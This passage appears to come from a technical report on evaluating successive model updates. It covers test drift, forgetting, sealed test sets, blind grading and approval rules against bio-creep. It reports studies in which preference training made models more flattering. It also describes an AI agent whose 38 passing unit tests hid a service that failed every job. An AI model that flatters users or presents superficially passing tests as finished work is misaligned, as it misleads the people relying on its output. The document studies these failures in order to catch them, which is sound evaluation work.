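*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of amplification mathematically. It notes that most earlier evidence is observational and often doesn't show whether the reward, the training method or both caused the increase. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which training on preferences and instructions increased flattery, while larger size and training for reasoning helped models resist it.

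Training can also use what people say about an answer instead of how much they liked it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) shows the model the user's next message and works out how the model would have answered the original question if it had seen that message first. It then trains the model to answer more in that way. Training on real conversations from WildChat improved the model's results on standard tests of alignment and instruction following without making its other abilities worse.

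The method still has to limit each lesson to the right requests. For instance, one user's request for vegan pasta shouldn't make the model give everyone vegan recipes. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) tries to solve this by working out when each change should apply and leaving out feedback that gives no reliable basis for a lasting change.

### What a net gain can hide

Suppose an update raises accuracy on 1,000 test cases from 80% to 83%. It could have fixed 30 cases and broken none, or it could have done this:

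| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The update fixed 8% of all cases and broke 5%, so one in 16 cases that used to work now fails. The two accuracy figures alone are also consistent with a far worse result, in which the update fixed all 200 old failures but broke 170 cases that used to work.

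Some of these changes may be random. If an unchanged model passes each case 90% of the time, about 9% of cases will pass the first run and fail the second, and another 9% will do the reverse. The team should run the old version twice to see how many results change without an update, then rerun each newly failing case several times.

The size of the suite also affects how strong the evidence is. With 100 cases, the same percentages would mean eight fixed and five broken. An update that was equally likely to fix or break a case would produce a gap at least that large 58% of the time. With 80 fixed and 50 broken, the figure is about 1%. The larger suite gives good evidence of a net improvement, but someone still has to read the 50 broken cases, because a wrong drug dose matters more than several clumsy sentences.

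The hidden losses can be large, as they were for Meta's chat characters. Over the versions before launch, the share of comparisons in which people preferred the characters' replies to GPT-4o's rose from 37.4% to 46.2%. But version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of hard math problems, while the Llama model it came from scored 68.0%. On a set of short programming tasks, it scored 66.6%, down from 86.0%. These losses may be acceptable in a model for casual conversation, but not in one that helps with homework.

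### Forgetting over repeated updates

Losing old abilities while learning new ones is called forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) measures it as the average drop in accuracy on $M$ tasks that the training did not target:

$$\text{average drop}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(A_j^{\text{before}}-A_j^{\text{after}}\right)$$

This average can hide losses as well. If one of five skills falls by 20 points and the other four rise by 5 points each, the average drop is zero.

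*Retaining by Doing* found that supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning across the tasks and models it compared. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation in *RL's Razor*. In their experiments, forgetting depended on how much training had changed the probabilities of the model's answers to the new task. Reinforcement learning trains on answers the model already gives, so it tends to keep the model close to the original, while fine-tuning on someone else's answers can move it much further away.

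This favours Cursor's method, but many small changes can still add up. If each update takes five hours, a company could make more than 30 in a week, so it should compare the current model with a much older version as well as the previous one. Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists a study in which models often lost solutions they had found earlier in training, under both methods. Another study it lists reduced forgetting by averaging models.

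An ability lost during fine-tuning may be recoverable. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that left out some of its rules. The models quickly stopped using those rules, but the network retained information about them for much longer. If larger models behave the same way, a team that notices a loss early may be able to reverse it with little effort.

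The best-supported way to limit forgetting is replay, which mixes older data into each round of training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replaying data from a model's original training greatly reduced forgetting. Training more gently also helps but takes many more steps, while replay lets a team train quickly without the model forgetting much. A team that doesn't have the original data can use the model to generate similar text. Replay doesn't prevent all forgetting, however. Meta mixed Llama's original fine-tuning data into its updates, and the model's score on MATH still fell by 17.5 points.

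Most of these studies cover one or a few rounds of training. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a longer loop in which each improved model collects better experience for the next round. Kongsilp ran such a loop with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks in a simulated online shop, and each night it trained on attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp then scored it from 0 to 100 on 50 tasks that it never trained on.

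The average score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there when the judge knew the true outcome. When the model judged its own work, the score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. In a year-long version, the model also saw the user's comments, but its average score peaked at 52 and ended at 5. Kongsilp tried four ways of adding trainable weights, three of them intended to protect earlier learning, and none prevented the decline.

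A separate program that read users' reactions did better, but it could count a polite reaction as a success. In three of five runs, the model's first night of training used one to three failed attempts for which the user had politely thanked it. The model then stopped completing purchases and never recovered. A later version of the program first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the runs that used the true outcome, but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Few reactions were clear enough to use, which left only about two lessons a day, though Kongsilp doesn't know whether this caused the decline.

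These results may not apply to larger models. Most of what this model learned was to finish a purchase, so a few bad training examples could undo nearly all of it. But the results do show a weakness of replay. Each night the model trained again on its 150 most recent examples, and in the run that collapsed with the improved program, it kept training on its early mistakes.

Training on correct examples can still make a model worse at skills the examples don't cover. In the customer-service experiment, Kongsilp also trained agents only on conversations that had truly succeeded. About three quarters of these involved airlines, where the agents succeeded most often. After 30 days, the larger agent's success rate had risen from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fallen from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which were not in its training examples. Balancing the replayed examples across skills might prevent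 this, but Kongsilp has not yet tested it.

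## Detecting tests that have drifted to match the model

A test that has drifted to match the model passes, so the results give a team no reason to look at it. To find such tests, the team has to know what causes drift and then check suspect tests against something the model has not influenced. Drift can come from an obvious decision, such as deleting a test, but it can also happen when every test stays the same and the people or the grader change.

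### Expected answers copied from the model

Tests drift most directly when someone records what the system does now as what it should do. Tools that generate regression tests for software usually accept a new test only if it passes on the current code. As Charoosaei and colleagues point out, when the code has a fault, this rule keeps the tests that enforce the fault and discards those that expose it. Their experiment included a few tests that exposed faults only because the researchers kept tests that ordinary tools discard.

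One of their planted faults made a function in SciPy, a scientific software library, raise an error when called with its default settings. The language model read this code and wrote a test that required the error. In 63% of the code changes, at least one test enforced a planted fault. When the researchers combined faults from many changes in one codebase, the developers' own tests caught only 14% to 30% of the faults.

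The obvious remedy is to write the expected answer from the specification before anyone sees the output. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tested this on ten real bugs. Five language models wrote checks from a plain-language requirement without seeing the code, and the checks agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program under test. However, the sample was small, and the researchers wrote each requirement after comparing the faulty code with the repaired code. Each requirement therefore described exactly the behaviour in question, which few specifications do.

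### How one reference program inflates progress

Teams also take expected answers from a program or model they already trust. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, measured how misleading this can be. They used programming contest problems, which come with "accepted" programs that solved them and others that failed. A good test should pass the accepted programs and reject the faulty ones.

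Two small language models read each problem and wrote up to three tests. Even on inputs where three accepted programs gave the same output, the models' expected outputs were right only 28% and 50% of the time on a set of 114 problems. A common shortcut is to replace the model's expected output with the output of one accepted program run on the same input.

Liang and colleagues applied this shortcut to a method that "evolves" tests. The method made six altered copies of the model's tests and kept up to three tests that together rejected the most faulty programs. They then compared how many other faulty programs the chosen tests and the model's first attempt rejected. Finally, they ran the chosen tests on the remaining accepted programs and removed any test on which those programs failed or disagreed.

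| Problems and model | Gain with one reference program | Gain after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 142 development problems, Qwen2.5 | 10.6 points | 0.0 |
| 142 development problems, Qwen3.5 | 13.4 points | −1.5 |
| 114 external problems, Qwen2.5 | 11.6 points | 2.1 |
| 114 external problems, Qwen3.5 | 12.6 points | 2.2 |

Relying on one reference program had inflated the gains by 9.5 to 14.9 percentage points, mainly because of invalid inputs. Suppose a problem guarantees that a list is never empty, but an altered test supplies an empty one. The reference program might print 0 while several faulty programs crash. The test then seems to have caught them, although no program had to handle that input. An automatic search rewarded for every rejected program will keep finding inputs like this.

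The audit also changed which method looked best. Asking the model for new tests two more times beat evolving the tests by 6 to 19 points, with the same total number of candidates.

One or two extra accepted programs were enough to detect most of the inflation. With two accepted programs instead of one, the apparent gains fell to around 4 points, and with three they fell to between 1.1 and 2.4. But programs can disagree about a good test. Two doctoral students reviewed 300 of the rejected inputs without knowing how the programs had behaved. Both students judged about 94% of the inputs invalid and just under 4% valid, after weighting for how the researchers drew the sample. It is therefore better to have a person review a test that programs disagree about than to delete it automatically.

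Liang and colleagues also tested whether feedback itself improves the tests. Over three rounds, they told the model which faulty programs its earlier tests had caught. A control received feedback in the same format, but with the matches shuffled so that it was mostly meaningless. On the external problems, real feedback scored 0.1 points higher than shuffled feedback with one model and 0.5 points lower with the other, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. A later trial on 138 more problems was also inconclusive. When a score rises during a feedback loop, the extra attempts and the prompt format may contribute more than the content of the feedback.

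The size of the inflation will differ elsewhere, since contest problems have exact answers and both models came from the same family. A chatbot team runs the same risk when it uses one strong model's replies as the answer key, because a new version can score higher by making the same mistakes as that model.

### Deleted and relabelled failures

Deleting a failing test raises the score almost as much as changing its expected answer to match the model's. If a model passes 80 of 100 tests and the team deletes ten failures, the score becomes 80 out of 90, or 89%. Relabelling the same ten as passes gives 90%. Deletion is harder to review later because the failing tests are gone.

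Deleting a failing test is often right. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) cites an older study of six Java programs in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code being tested no longer existed. But a person or coding agent under pressure to get all tests passing may delete a test that correctly detected a problem.

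Milanese and colleagues studied 114,134 code changes that 391 Java projects accepted between January 2025 and April 2026. Among changes of similar size in the same project, those made with a coding agent had 23% to 49% lower odds of deleting tests than those made without one. They were also less likely to modify tests and more likely to add them. The data therefore doesn't support the idea that agents routinely delete inconvenient tests, but it excludes deletions that reviewers rejected.

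Leaving old tests alone causes a different problem, because they can keep passing without checking the updated behaviour. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three coding agents repaired failing tests well but did worst on these outdated tests. The agents start from failures, which these tests don't produce.

A team can make deletions visible by moving retired tests to an archive and recording why each was retired and who approved it. The team should also report the number of tests next to every score.

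### Reviewers who see the judge's grade first

Having a person check an LLM judge's grades can cause drift, even though it seems like a safeguard against it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 paid online workers labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about the pandemic in New York. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, which they could reject.

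| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that a majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, using the majority's labels as the answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's measured performance rose by 0.32 although its labels were identical. Llama's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when its own suggestions had influenced the answer key. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the effect. The suggestions did not save time, but people who saw them felt more confident.

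The jump in unanimous labels matters because teams often treat agreement between reviewers as evidence that a grade is right. When the reviewers have all seen the same suggestion, their grades are no longer independent.

This experiment can't show which labels were better, since the task was subjective and even unaided workers often disagreed. Experts may also be harder to sway than online workers. But other research suggests the influence can do harm. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a model's labels made people less accurate when the model was wrong.

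*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) calls this habit the "rubber-stamp effect" and discusses two alternatives. People can grade without seeing the judge's scores, which removes the influence but leaves them to do all the work. Or experts can list the information a good answer must contain, and a model can check only whether each item is there. Such lists work well for facts but are harder to apply to tone or judgment.

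Many review tools, including the one Lee and Kahng built for prompts, show the LLM judge's rating before the reviewer decides. If the tools asked reviewers to record their own grade first, reviewers would still get a second opinion, but it wouldn't influence their initial grade.

### Users who adapt to the model

Tests can drift even when their answers are correct, because users learn what a model can do and change what they ask. New tests drawn from recent conversations reflect those changes.

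Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much users adapt to a newer model. They gave 1,893 people at least ten tries to recreate a picture with an image generator. People who used DALL-E 3 came closer than those who used the older DALL-E 2. Running the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 produced 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people changing their prompts to suit the newer model. A test suite of old prompts would therefore have missed about half of the improvement, and comparing each model on its own users' prompts would have attributed all of it to the model.

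Changes in what people ask can also raise a score even as users get less from the product. Suppose a chatbot succeeds on 90% of routine requests and 30% of difficult ones. If 40% of requests are difficult, its overall success rate is 66%. Disappointed users then make fewer difficult requests, and the share of difficult requests falls to 10%. The overall success rate rises to 84%, though the chatbot is no better at either kind of request.

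A model's success rate can also fall when the model gets better. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which 100 users of each of two models ask for help with a routine email. Both models write a usable draft 90% of the time, but the new model's drafts are far more often excellent. An excellent draft encourages the user to try something difficult next, so in the second round the old model gets 80 routine and 10 difficult requests, while the new model gets 10 routine and 80 difficult ones. The new model is just as good at routine requests and much better at difficult ones (70% usable, compared with 30%), but its success rate over both rounds is 81%, compared with 87% for the old model.

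Li's example is theoretical, but it gives a team practical reasons to record the kind and difficulty of each request. With these records, the team can report success separately for each kind and calculate an overall score using a fixed mixture of requests. Neither step recovers the requests that users have stopped making, so the team also needs old conversations or people to deliberately try hard tasks.

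### Graders trained together with the model

Some training methods change the grader and the model in turn. The rationale is that a fixed rubric suits only one stage of training. *EvoRubrics* (2026) notes that a strict rubric may give every early answer a low score, which leaves the model with little to learn from.

*EvoLM* (Li, Xin et al., 2026) trained one language model to write both answers and the rubrics for grading them. The model spent 50 steps learning to write answers that scored well on its rubrics, then 50 learning to write better rubrics, and repeated this cycle. A separate small model, whose weights stayed fixed, applied the rubrics.

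No person decided which answers were good. Instead, the main version of the method paired a recent answer with one from earlier in training and assumed that the recent one was better. Each rubric earned a reward of

$$R=0.7\,(s_{\text{recent}}-s_{\text{earlier}})+0.3\,F$$

where the two $s$ values are the judge's scores for the answers, from 0 to 1, and $F$ is 1 if the rubric is in the right format and 0 otherwise.

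This reward is reasonable only while the model is improving. Suppose training has merely made the answers longer. A rubric that favours length might score the recent answer 0.9 and the earlier one 0.5, for a reward of 0.58. A rubric that correctly scores them as equal would earn 0.30. The method would then teach the grader to give higher scores to whatever the model had started doing, so the training itself would cause test drift.

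The results suggest that this did not happen on a large scale. EvoLM averaged 69.3% on twelve outside benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for a model trained with rubrics written by GPT-4.1. The best version in which the researchers finished training the rubric writer before training the model averaged 68.3%, so training the two together added only one percentage point. Developers most need rubrics for open-ended writing, and on AlpacaEval, the benchmark for that task, EvoLM scored 42.2%, compared with 45.5% for the model trained on GPT-4.1's rubrics.

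The rubrics became more concrete after training. Criteria that were only a label, such as "accuracy", fell from 21.9% of the total to 0.3%, while criteria containing a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. In one maths problem, 80% of the marks depended on the answer being 144. A small judge can check this easily, but if the rubric writer gets the number wrong, the judge will fail every correct answer.

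A grader's score on a fixed benchmark did not show whether the grader was good to train against. A conventional reward model scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, which tests whether graders can pick out the better answer, while EvoLM's rubrics scored 46.0%. Yet the model trained with that reward model had the lowest average on the outside benchmarks, 59.7%. Li and colleagues also compared EvoLM's rubrics with experts' rubrics for health questions. The two sets of rubrics ranked pairs of answers the same way 58.4% of the time, more than GPT-4.1's 52.5% but not far above chance.

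Researchers are still developing these methods. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), for example, also updates the model and its rubrics together, and compares its method with EvoLM. Changing rubrics may be useful in training, but they are unsuitable for acceptance tests because scores from different versions of a rubric can't be compared.

### Measuring a change in what a rubric means

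A rubric can produce different results even when its wording and its judge stay the same. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tracked a model as it learned to generate pictures of people wearing chosen clothes. The judge marked 11% of rubric items as failed at the start of training, 3% when the reward peaked, and 19% by the end. The paper treats this as evidence that the judge graded similar pictures differently at different times. But the pictures were also changing, so the failure rates alone can't show that the judge's grading changed.

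Regrading saved answers, as in *Who Drifted*, isolates the grader's part. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, propose a measure based on this idea:

$$\text{drift}_t=1-\text{corr}(s_t,s_0)$$

Here $s_0$ is the set of original scores of the saved answers on one criterion, $s_t$ is the set of their current scores, and corr is the correlation between them. Drift is 0 if the grader ranks the answers exactly as before and grows as the rankings diverge. For example, if two neighbouring answers out of five swap places, the rank correlation is 0.9 and the drift is 0.1. Shan and Shao suggest that a large enough rise should lead to a human audit or a new rubric. They have not tested the measure and leave its validation to future work.

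The formula has weaknesses that a team can see without an experiment. Suppose a grader originally gave five answers 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10 and now gives them 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The order is the same, so the measure is 0, but if the pass mark is 6, four answers now pass instead of two. A team should therefore also track the pass rate on the saved answers.

The measure also detects only some of the problems that Shan and Shao want it to catch. They list three causes of drift: the model's answers change, the model learns to satisfy a criterion's wording but not its purpose, or the grader changes. If the judge and the rubric's text are fixed, the scores of saved answers will stay the same apart from random variation, even if the newest answers exploit the wording. To catch that, people have to grade new answers too. A rise in the measure also can't show whether the grader has got better or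 worse.

### Scoring both models on both sets of tests

In the earlier example of twenty failures, scoring both versions against both sets of answers split the rise evenly between the model and the answer key. The split is not always so clear:

| | Old tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 90% |
| New model | 83% | 92% |

Anyone who saw only the old model on the old tests and the new model on the new tests would report a rise of 12 points. The table allows two ways of dividing it:

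$$12=\underbrace{(83-80)}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{(92-83)}_{\text{tests}}=\underbrace{(92-90)}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{(90-80)}_{\text{tests}}$$

The model contributed 3 points measured on the old tests, or 2 points measured on the new ones. The remaining 9 or 10 points came from changes to the tests. Neither split is more correct, so the team should report both.

The two figures can differ because the old model passes every test that was changed to match its output, while the new model may not. Suppose the old model failed ten tests in a suite of 100, and the team changed their expected answers to match its output. The new model passes three more of the 90 unaltered tests than the old one did but matches only nine of the ten changed answers, so it gains only two tests overall. With numbers this small, the team should also repeat the runs to rule out chance.

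As before, the table shows where the change occurred but not whether it was justified, because the four numbers are the same whether the ten new answers are right or wrong.

Scoring a few models from other developers gives another clue. If the team has repaired broken tests, most capable models should score higher, as eight unchanged models did when researchers corrected the answers in Humanity's Last Exam. If only the team's own model improves, the new answers may just reflect how that model tends to respond. But models from different companies often share mistakes, so the team still needs evidence from outside the feedback loop to decide whether the changes were right.

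### Regrading the altered tests

The cheapest check is to have experts reconsider every test the team changed. They see the input, the relevant part of the specification, and the old and new expected answers, in random order and with no sign of which is which. The set should also include some failed tests that nobody changed, with the model's output as the alternative answer. Otherwise the experts will know that the team changed every test they see.

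If the experts in the example uphold six of the ten changes and reverse the other four, the old model scores 86% and the new one scores 88% or 89%, depending on whether the six include the changed answer that the new model missed. The improvement is still 2 or 3 points, but the team has a defensible figure for the model's overall performance.

With two experts and 20 cases, this takes a few hours. It covers only tests that somebody changed, so it misses tests that were wrong from the start. It also misses deleted tests unless the team has kept them. The experts can also make the same mistake. Liang and colleagues' two reviewers gave the same label to 275 of 300 inputs, but the researchers acknowledge that people with similar training may share misunderstandings. Neither reviewer used the label "ambiguous", which is surprising for so many disputed cases.

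### Keeping a sealed set

A sealed set is a group of test cases that the team uses rarely and hides from the people and processes that change the model. This prevents people from editing the expected answers to match the model's output, and automatic processes from searching for weaknesses in the tests. If scores rise 12 points on the ordinary suite but only 2 or 3 on the sealed set, the team has good evidence that most of the 12-point rise did not come from improvements in the model.

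The main drawback is that when the new model fails a sealed case, the developers can't read the case to find out why, because a case they have read is no longer sealed. Someone outside the development team also has to look after the set and run the tests. The set needs to be fairly large, too. With 400 cases and a score near 85%, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way, which is more than the improvement in the example. Comparing the two versions case by case gives a more precise result. Each use also makes the set slightly less reliable as a test, even if nobody reads the cases.

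If the same people wrote the sealed and open tests at the same time, the sealed answers probably include mistakes that the team has since corrected in the open tests. A model that gives the corrected answers would then score low on the sealed tests, which would make a justified correction look like drift.

A sealed test also goes out of date. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly by today's facts, but 10% of the sealed answers are outdated. If the outdated answers are spread evenly and the model never gives them, it will score only 81%, and a model that has learned nothing new might score higher. The questions go out of date too. Li cites a comparison in which public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were less useful than recent ones for predicting how models would perform in current use.

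The usual solution is to replace part of the set regularly, for example a quarter of it every three months. The retired cases can join the open suite, where developers can learn from them. As with any change to the tests, the team should run the old model on the new cases too. Even with these replacements, a set won't stay difficult for long. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study of 60 benchmarks that looked for "saturation", meaning that the best models' scores had become too close to tell apart. Saturation affected 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old, but also 42.9% of those less than two years old.

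### Grading new user requests blind

To get evidence about current use, the team can draw a random sample of requests that arrived after it last changed the tests. Both model versions answer each request, and experts grade the answers against the specification without knowing which version wrote them or how the LLM judge scored them. Nobody had these requests when revising the tests or training the model, so neither can have been fitted to them.

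This check takes the most work. If two experts each spend five minutes on each of 200 requests, they will spend about 33 hours in total, and they will have to do it again for the next release. A sample of 200 requests will also contain few or no examples of rare failures, even serious ones.

Graders' criteria can still drift when they grade blind, so some graders should be new to the product. The sample is also limited to requests that users still make. If the team has released the new version to some users, it should draw requests from users of both versions and run both models on all of them, as Jahani and colleagues did with image prompts. The team can then distinguish improvements in the model's answers from changes in what users ask.

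### Testing the suite with faulty models

The remaining check is to build versions of the model with known faults and confirm that the suite rejects them. For a banking chatbot, the team could delete the rule about other people's credit scores, add an instruction to agree with every customer, or supply last year's fees. Old faulty versions kept for pruning the suite are even better, because their faults arose by accident.

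Running old and new test suites on the same faulty versions of the model can detect drift directly. If last year's suite rejected nine out of ten faulty versions and today's rejects six, at least three versions that used to fail now pass. The team can then look up which change to the tests was responsible and whether anyone intended it.

Results from ordinary software suggest that test suites miss more faults than their developers expect. Charoosaei and colleagues planted faults in recently changed code and found that existing tests caught 59% of them in SciPy, 54% in the quantum computing library Qiskit, and 16% in the part of the data library pandas that they examined. Some of the missed changes were harmless, so the true detection rates are somewhat higher.

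A suite that rejected everything would pass this check, so the team also needs a few good versions that the suite should accept, preferably ones that word their answers differently. Liang and colleagues report both measures for the same reason.

Each faulty version takes time to build and requires a full run of the suite. A bigger limitation is that people plant only the faults they can think of. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) gives an example from an automated system in which AI agents use a product, report what breaks, and write and merge the fixes. To test its quality checks, the system regularly mixed bad items into one product's real output. For more than 70 rounds, the checks caught only a third of the items that were true but stale or unoriginal, and a panel of three language models gave inconsistent results. Fixed rules, including lists of stale stories, then raised the rate to 100%.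 The planted faults had become another set of tests to fit, so the improvement is real for the listed stories but is weak evidence that the checks would catch stale items nobody has listed.

A team that has just revised its suite should start by regrading the altered tests, which is the least expensive check and addresses the most urgent question. The faulty versions are reusable, so they are worth running after every major revision. The sealed set and the blind grading of new requests cost more, so they are best saved for important releases and for when the cheaper checks have raised doubts.

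### Why authors should not be the only testers

Tests can match a system too closely from the start if the same person or agent writes both. In Roy's system, an AI agent built a service for testing trading strategies on past data. It also wrote 38 unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. Among other things, they checked how the service handled web requests and tracked each job's progress, and all of them passed.

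The agent had never connected the part that runs the simulation to its sources of prices and fees, so the service accepted every job and immediately failed it. The agent's 38 tests were accurate about the pieces they covered, but nobody had started the service and sent it a job, as a user would.

Roy's remedy separates the author from the tester. The author writes a "test card", a list of exact commands and expected results that any user could follow. A new agent then carries out the steps in a clean copy of the software. It sees only the card, not the author's notes or conversation. It may not edit the product, and software checks afterwards that it didn't. Roy uses the weakest available model because a stronger one might work out what an incomplete card meant and hide the gap. For the trading service, the card would have to include submitting a job and waiting for its result. Those steps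 would have exposed the failure at once.

Roy reports that the system merged more than 1,094 code changes without causing a regression. As Roy acknowledges, this counts only regressions that the system's own tests detected, so drift in those tests would not show up in the figure.

The test card has a similar weakness, since the author still writes it. An agent that misunderstands what the user wants will build that misunderstanding into both the product and the card, and the tester will confirm it. It would be safer for someone who knows the users to write the card from the specification before the author starts work.

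## Approving one update after another

An approval rule that is sound for one update can still fail over many, even if the tests have not drifted. Small losses that each pass the rule can add up to a large one. Every time a team scores another candidate on the same test cases, it also gets another chance to approve one that scored well by luck. Most of the research on these problems comes from machine learning competitions and from medicine, where makers of diagnostic software want to keep improving it after approval.

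### How much worse an update may be

Few updates improve everything, so a rule that refused any loss at all would refuse most of them. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call an update acceptable if no measure gets worse by more than a fixed amount and at least one gets better. That amount is the non-inferiority margin, a term borrowed from drug trials. In symbols, an update is acceptable if

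$$m_k(\text{new})\ge m_k(\text{old})-\varepsilon_k \text{ for every } k, \quad\text{and}\quad m_k(\text{new})>m_k(\text{old}) \text{ for at least one } k$$

where $m_k$ is the model's true performance on measure $k$ and $\varepsilon_k$ is the margin for that measure.

One of their examples is ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. It caught 87% of blockages (its sensitivity) and cleared 89% of the other scans (its specificity). With a margin of 5 points on both, an update that scored 83% and 92% would be acceptable, but one that scored 81% and 95% would not.

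A team sees only results on a sample, so it has to test whether the true loss is within the margin. Suppose an update to a chatbot fixes 20 of 500 test cases and breaks 25. The score falls by 1 point, with a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the team can be 95% confident that the true loss is below 3.2 points. The update passes on this measure with a margin of 5 points but fails with a margin of 3. The update also needs a clear gain on some other measure.

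A different kind of check tests only whether the new score differs significantly from the old one. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's medical regulator uses this check when a manufacturer retrains a device on new data. If performance doesn't differ significantly from that of the last registered version, the change counts as minor and the manufacturer can handle it internally.

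This check is easier to pass with a small test set. With 100 cases, an update that fixes two and breaks eight lowers the score by 6 points, but the difference is not significant (p = 0.11). A non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin would reject the update, because the true loss could plausibly be as large as 11 points. The Chinese rule does have the advantage of comparing each change with the last registered version, so a series of minor changes can't keep moving the baseline.

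### Bio-creep

Bio-creep is a gradual decline through a series of updates that each passed an approval test. Feng and colleagues simulate it with a margin of 5 points and two measures. Each update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the measure that falls alternates from one update to the next.

| Update | Measure A, compared with the original | Measure B, compared with the original | Acceptable compared with its predecessor? | Acceptable compared with the original? |
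|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | +1.25 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | −1.25 | −1.25 | Yes | No |
| 3 | −3.75 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | −2.5 | −2.5 | Yes | No |
| 20 | −12.5 | −12.5 | Yes | No |

Every update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but after 20 updates both measures are down 12.5 points. If each update also had to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved version, the second update would be rejected because it is worse than the original on both measures.

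This can happen without anyone intending it. Feng and colleagues point out that a manufacturer may keep making its model simpler or cheaper, or may repeatedly fit it too closely to its training data. The same could happen to a chatbot team that cuts the cost of each release.

Comparing an update only with its predecessor does not limit the total loss, because each update can lose up to another full margin. Comparing it with all earlier approved versions keeps each measure within one margin of its best value so far.

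### Six policies compared

Even a comparison with all earlier versions relies on samples, so some bad updates will pass by chance. Feng and colleagues designed two policies that limit how often this happens.

The first policy limits bad approvals, meaning approvals of updates that are unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. In the simulations, the expected number of bad approvals had to stay at or below 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Spread evenly, this error budget allows each update about a 1.3% chance of wrongly passing. When an update leaves the window, its share of the budget becomes available again. With an endless window, the budget would run out and good updates would have almost no chance of approval.

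The policy tests each update against the oldest approved version first and stops at the first failure. These repeated comparisons need no further correction, because the policy approves a bad update only if the update passes the first comparison it should fail.

The second policy gives a developer a larger error budget after a proven improvement. It divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new "benchmarks". A benchmark is an approved version that tests have shown to be better than the previous benchmark on at least one measure and no worse on any. A developer can't earn extra budget by switching between two equally good versions, since neither is an improvement on the other.

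Feng and colleagues compared these with four simpler policies, running each simulation 50 times. The table shows specificity, and sensitivity differed from it by at most half a point.

| Policy | Steady decline: final version | Rises and falls: final version | Large improvements: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | Close to guessing | 71.2% | 79.0% |
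| Compare with the original only | 77.8% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with the current version only | 71.9% | 80.1% | 77.0% |
| Compare with all, limit bad approvals | 78.1% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Compare with all, larger budget after improvements | 78.2% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Each simple comparison failed in a different situation. Comparing with the current version allowed bio-creep when the proposals steadily declined. Comparing with the original prevented that, but once the model had improved, an update could lose most of the gains and still beat the original. In the simulation with rises and falls, comparing with the original led to up to 6.3 bad approvals in a window of 15 rounds, while the two stricter policies led to none.

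The main drawback of the stricter policies was that they delayed improvements. In the third simulation, every proposal was supposed to be 4 points better on both measures than the version in use. The first strict policy approved about three updates in 20 rounds, while the policy that compared proposals with the original approved about 16. All the policies that allowed updates ended at about 80%, but users of the strict ones spent longer with worse versions. Another simulation, in which the developer retrained the model on growing amounts of data, gave a similar result. Specificity averaged 85.8% over time under the strict policies and 92.8% under the policy of approving everything, but it finished at about 95% under both.

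So strict policies are worth the delay if the developer is likely to propose some updates that trade quality for lower cost, but they mostly slow things down if nearly every update is a real improvement. Feng and colleagues designed the first two simulations to make the policies fail, so those results don't show how common bio-creep is. They also concede that their two strict policies can't limit errors indefinitely without seriously delaying good updates. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and that the automatic policy handle updates in between.

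### When users and their needs change

The guarantees assume that the population stays the same, or at least that better versions stay better. Feng and colleagues tested this with proposals that were worse than the current version on average. When every version's performance rose and fell together, the first strict policy still made almost no bad approvals. But when different versions were better at different times, the policy approved updates that were good only briefly. Its final version had a specificity of 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for the original model. Averaged over the whole period, the gap was 2.4 points.

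Past data is of little use for predicting the future in that situation, and even defining a bad approval is difficult, since an update that looks bad this month may be the best one next month. The researchers recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using either policy.

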